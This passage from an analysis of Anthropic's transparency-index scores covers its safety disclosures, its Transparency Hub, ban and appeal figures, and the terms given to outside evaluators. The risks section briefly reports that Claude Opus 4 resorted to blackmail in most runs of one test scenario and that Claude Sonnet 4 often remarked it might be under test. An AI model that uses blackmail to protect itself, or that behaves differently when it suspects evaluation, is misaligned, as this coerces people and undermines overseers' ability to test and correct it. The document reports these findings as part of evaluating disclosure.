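The whistleblower point looks generous. According to the notes, a company should disclose that it has a policy, what protections it offers, how it handles reports and any external oversight. The Index team relied on a passage in the Responsible Scaling Policy in which Anthropic promises that it "will also establish a policy" to protect staff from retaliation. That passage covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and mentions no external oversight.

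### Risks, safeguards and release

Anthropic earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% for model mitigations, mostly through the system card for Claude 4. The card includes results that reflect badly on the model, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in 84% of runs of one artificial scenario. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 4 commented more often than earlier models that it might be in a test.

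For the point on how well its safeguards work, Anthropic published test results with and without them. With its stricter protections on, Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the usage policy, and the protections blocked every harmful answer to the biology prompts. The team gave Anthropic the point even though Anthropic had not published such comparisons for every safeguard. For instance, Anthropic has some protections against chemical weapons but ran no specific tests of its own on chemical risks.

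Anthropic also described how it protects Claude's weights from theft, including by limiting how much data can leave its systems and requiring two people to approve certain actions. The public can learn a good deal from these disclosures about what Anthropic tests and what it found, although outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests.

In the release subdomain, Anthropic missed only the points for quantization and for a roadmap of future models. It promises at least six months' notice before retiring a public model, and it publishes the thresholds at which a model needs stronger protections. One threshold is the ability to do all the work of a junior, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

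### Usage data

Two of Anthropic's three points for usage data came from its Economic Index. One was for releasing anonymized data that sort conversations by type of task. The other was for publishing the top 30 countries by share of total use and the top 20 by use per person.

Anthropic began the series in February 2025, so neither point could have come from it in the 2024 edition. The studies help researchers see what people do with Claude but don't include the total number of queries.

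The third point was for naming the distribution channels from which Anthropic receives usage data. Anthropic replied with a list of all its channels without saying which ones send it data, but the team accepted the answer.

### What the Transparency Hub contains

The Transparency Hub is the section of Anthropic's website with its model summaries, enforcement figures and voluntary commitments. Anthropic announced it on February 27, 2025, according to Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs. Only the 2025 edition of the Index is recent enough to reflect it.

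According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, Anthropic intended the Hub to meet the documentation requirements of many different transparency initiatives. It soon used the Hub this way in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which appeared on an OECD website. The company answered a question there about how it classifies risks by referring readers to the Hub.

The Hub has grown since the Index team scored it. In the October 2026 edition of its model summaries, Anthropic (2026) describes recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and explains selected safety results in plain language. On the commitments page, Anthropic (2026) now also covers the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to comply with a California law on advanced AI, and the risk reports it publishes every three to six months.

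The enforcement page has changed the most. At launch, it showed figures for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The Index team used the next set, published in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The latest figures are in Anthropic (2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
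| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, so the number rose almost eightfold in the following six months. Reversals also rose, from about 3% of appeals in early 2025 to about 11% in early 2026.

These figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason. More people may have misused Claude, or Anthropic may have become better at catching them. By January 2026 it had also widened its description of the bans to include breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on unsupported regions. That makes comparisons with earlier periods unreliable, but it doesn't explain the later jump, because the description didn't change again. The Index's sample answer for this indicator gives counts for each type of violation, but the notes require only some enforcement statistics, so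 Anthropic's totals were enough.

### How many points the Hub added

The Hub is the only source for three of Anthropic's points and one of several for eight more, by a rough, unofficial count of the sources listed for each indicator. The Index team did not estimate the Hub's effect on Anthropic's score.

The three points with no other source are for detection of machine-generated content, enforcement figures and government commitments. Without them, Anthropic would have scored 43 and still finished fourth, two points ahead of Google. Without all eleven, it would have scored 35, level with OpenAI and behind Google and Amazon.

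The lower figure almost certainly exaggerates the Hub's importance, because Anthropic had published most of the same information elsewhere.

| Indicator | Evidence outside the Hub | Point likely without the Hub? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities evaluation | Benchmark results in the launch announcement | Yes |
| External risk evaluation | Outside testers named in the system card | Yes |
| Mitigations taxonomy (list of safeguards) | System card, report on stricter protections | Probably |
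| Mitigations mapped to risks | The same documents | Probably |
| Release stages | System card, launch posts quoting early customers | Probably |
| Risk thresholds | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes |
| Distribution channels | Developer documentation, product page | Yes |
| Regional policy variations | Usage policy, Anthropic's reply to the team | Unclear |

The list of safeguards is a little uncertain because the notes require it to be complete, and the Hub added some measures, such as those for elections. The point for regional variations is the hardest to judge. A company with the same rules everywhere has to say so, but Anthropic objected that "we should not need to say that explicitly". The team gave it the point anyway, perhaps because of the objection itself.

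The Hub probably added three or four points. The number could be smaller, since Anthropic might have given the same facts directly to the team, as it seems to have done for model dependencies.

Two of the three points that depend on the Hub are for questions on enforcement figures and government commitments that were not in the 2024 Index. Wan and colleagues carried over the third question, on machine-generated content, from earlier editions. None of the three is in the upstream domain, where Anthropic loses the most points. The Hub has a section on training data for each model, but the entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 still mentions cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", the phrase that the team found too vague in 2025.

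Two of the three points also rest on fairly thin disclosures. A company earns the point for government commitments only if it lists all of them. Anthropic (2025) listed eight in August 2025, including those it made at the White House and at the AI summit in Seoul. The list left out the European Union's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, so it may have been incomplete.

For machine-generated content, the team had only indirect evidence that Anthropic does not watermark Claude's text (hide a detectable signal in it). In the passage the team relied on, Anthropic wrote only that companies mostly watermark images and that it was following developments in the field. By July 2026, Anthropic had changed the passage to say that it was preparing to comply with applicable laws. The new wording is less clear about what Anthropic does now, so Anthropic might not earn the point again.

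### Zeros on subjects the Hub covers

On four other indicators, the team listed the Hub as a source but gave Anthropic no point. Two of these, on basic model properties and on the capabilities Anthropic optimized for, would probably still be zeros. The latest model summaries have an entry called "Model architecture and training methodology", but it describes only the training, in two general sentences. The summaries also list what each model is best at, such as "well-scoped everyday tasks", fixing bugs and creating documents for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but a model's strengths don't show which capabilities Anthropic optimized for.

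The third zero was for misuse incident reporting. Anthropic publishes cases of misuse and the number of child safety reports it makes, but the indicator requires a policy on how quickly it responds to reports and when it makes cases public.

It looks odd that Anthropic missed the point for misuse, where it regularly publishes cases, but earned the one for security incidents, such as data breaches. Its staff told the team that they made no commitment to disclose security incidents and promised only to respond "promptly", although the company's disclosure policy promises an acknowledgment within three business days. Anthropic's latest enforcement page has a section for reports on misuse, but still no rule for when it publishes them.

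The last of the four zeros was for pre-deployment risk evaluation. Anthropic earned the separate point on external risk evaluation by naming its outside testers, but the pre-deployment indicator also required it to disclose the terms, such as who controls the results, and any payments between the parties. The Hub covered a few practical conditions in August 2025. Outside testers used Anthropic's API with settings that prevented the storage of their content, and Anthropic said it might fund some evaluations. It did not explain whether testers could publish their findings without its approval.

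Anthropic answered that question for some evaluators in its October 2026 announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's terms are much closer to the Index's sample answer, in which METR decides whether to release its results and the developer only reviews them first. To earn the point under the 2025 rules, Anthropic would need to show that such terms covered pre-release testing of its flagship model, and to disclose any payments.
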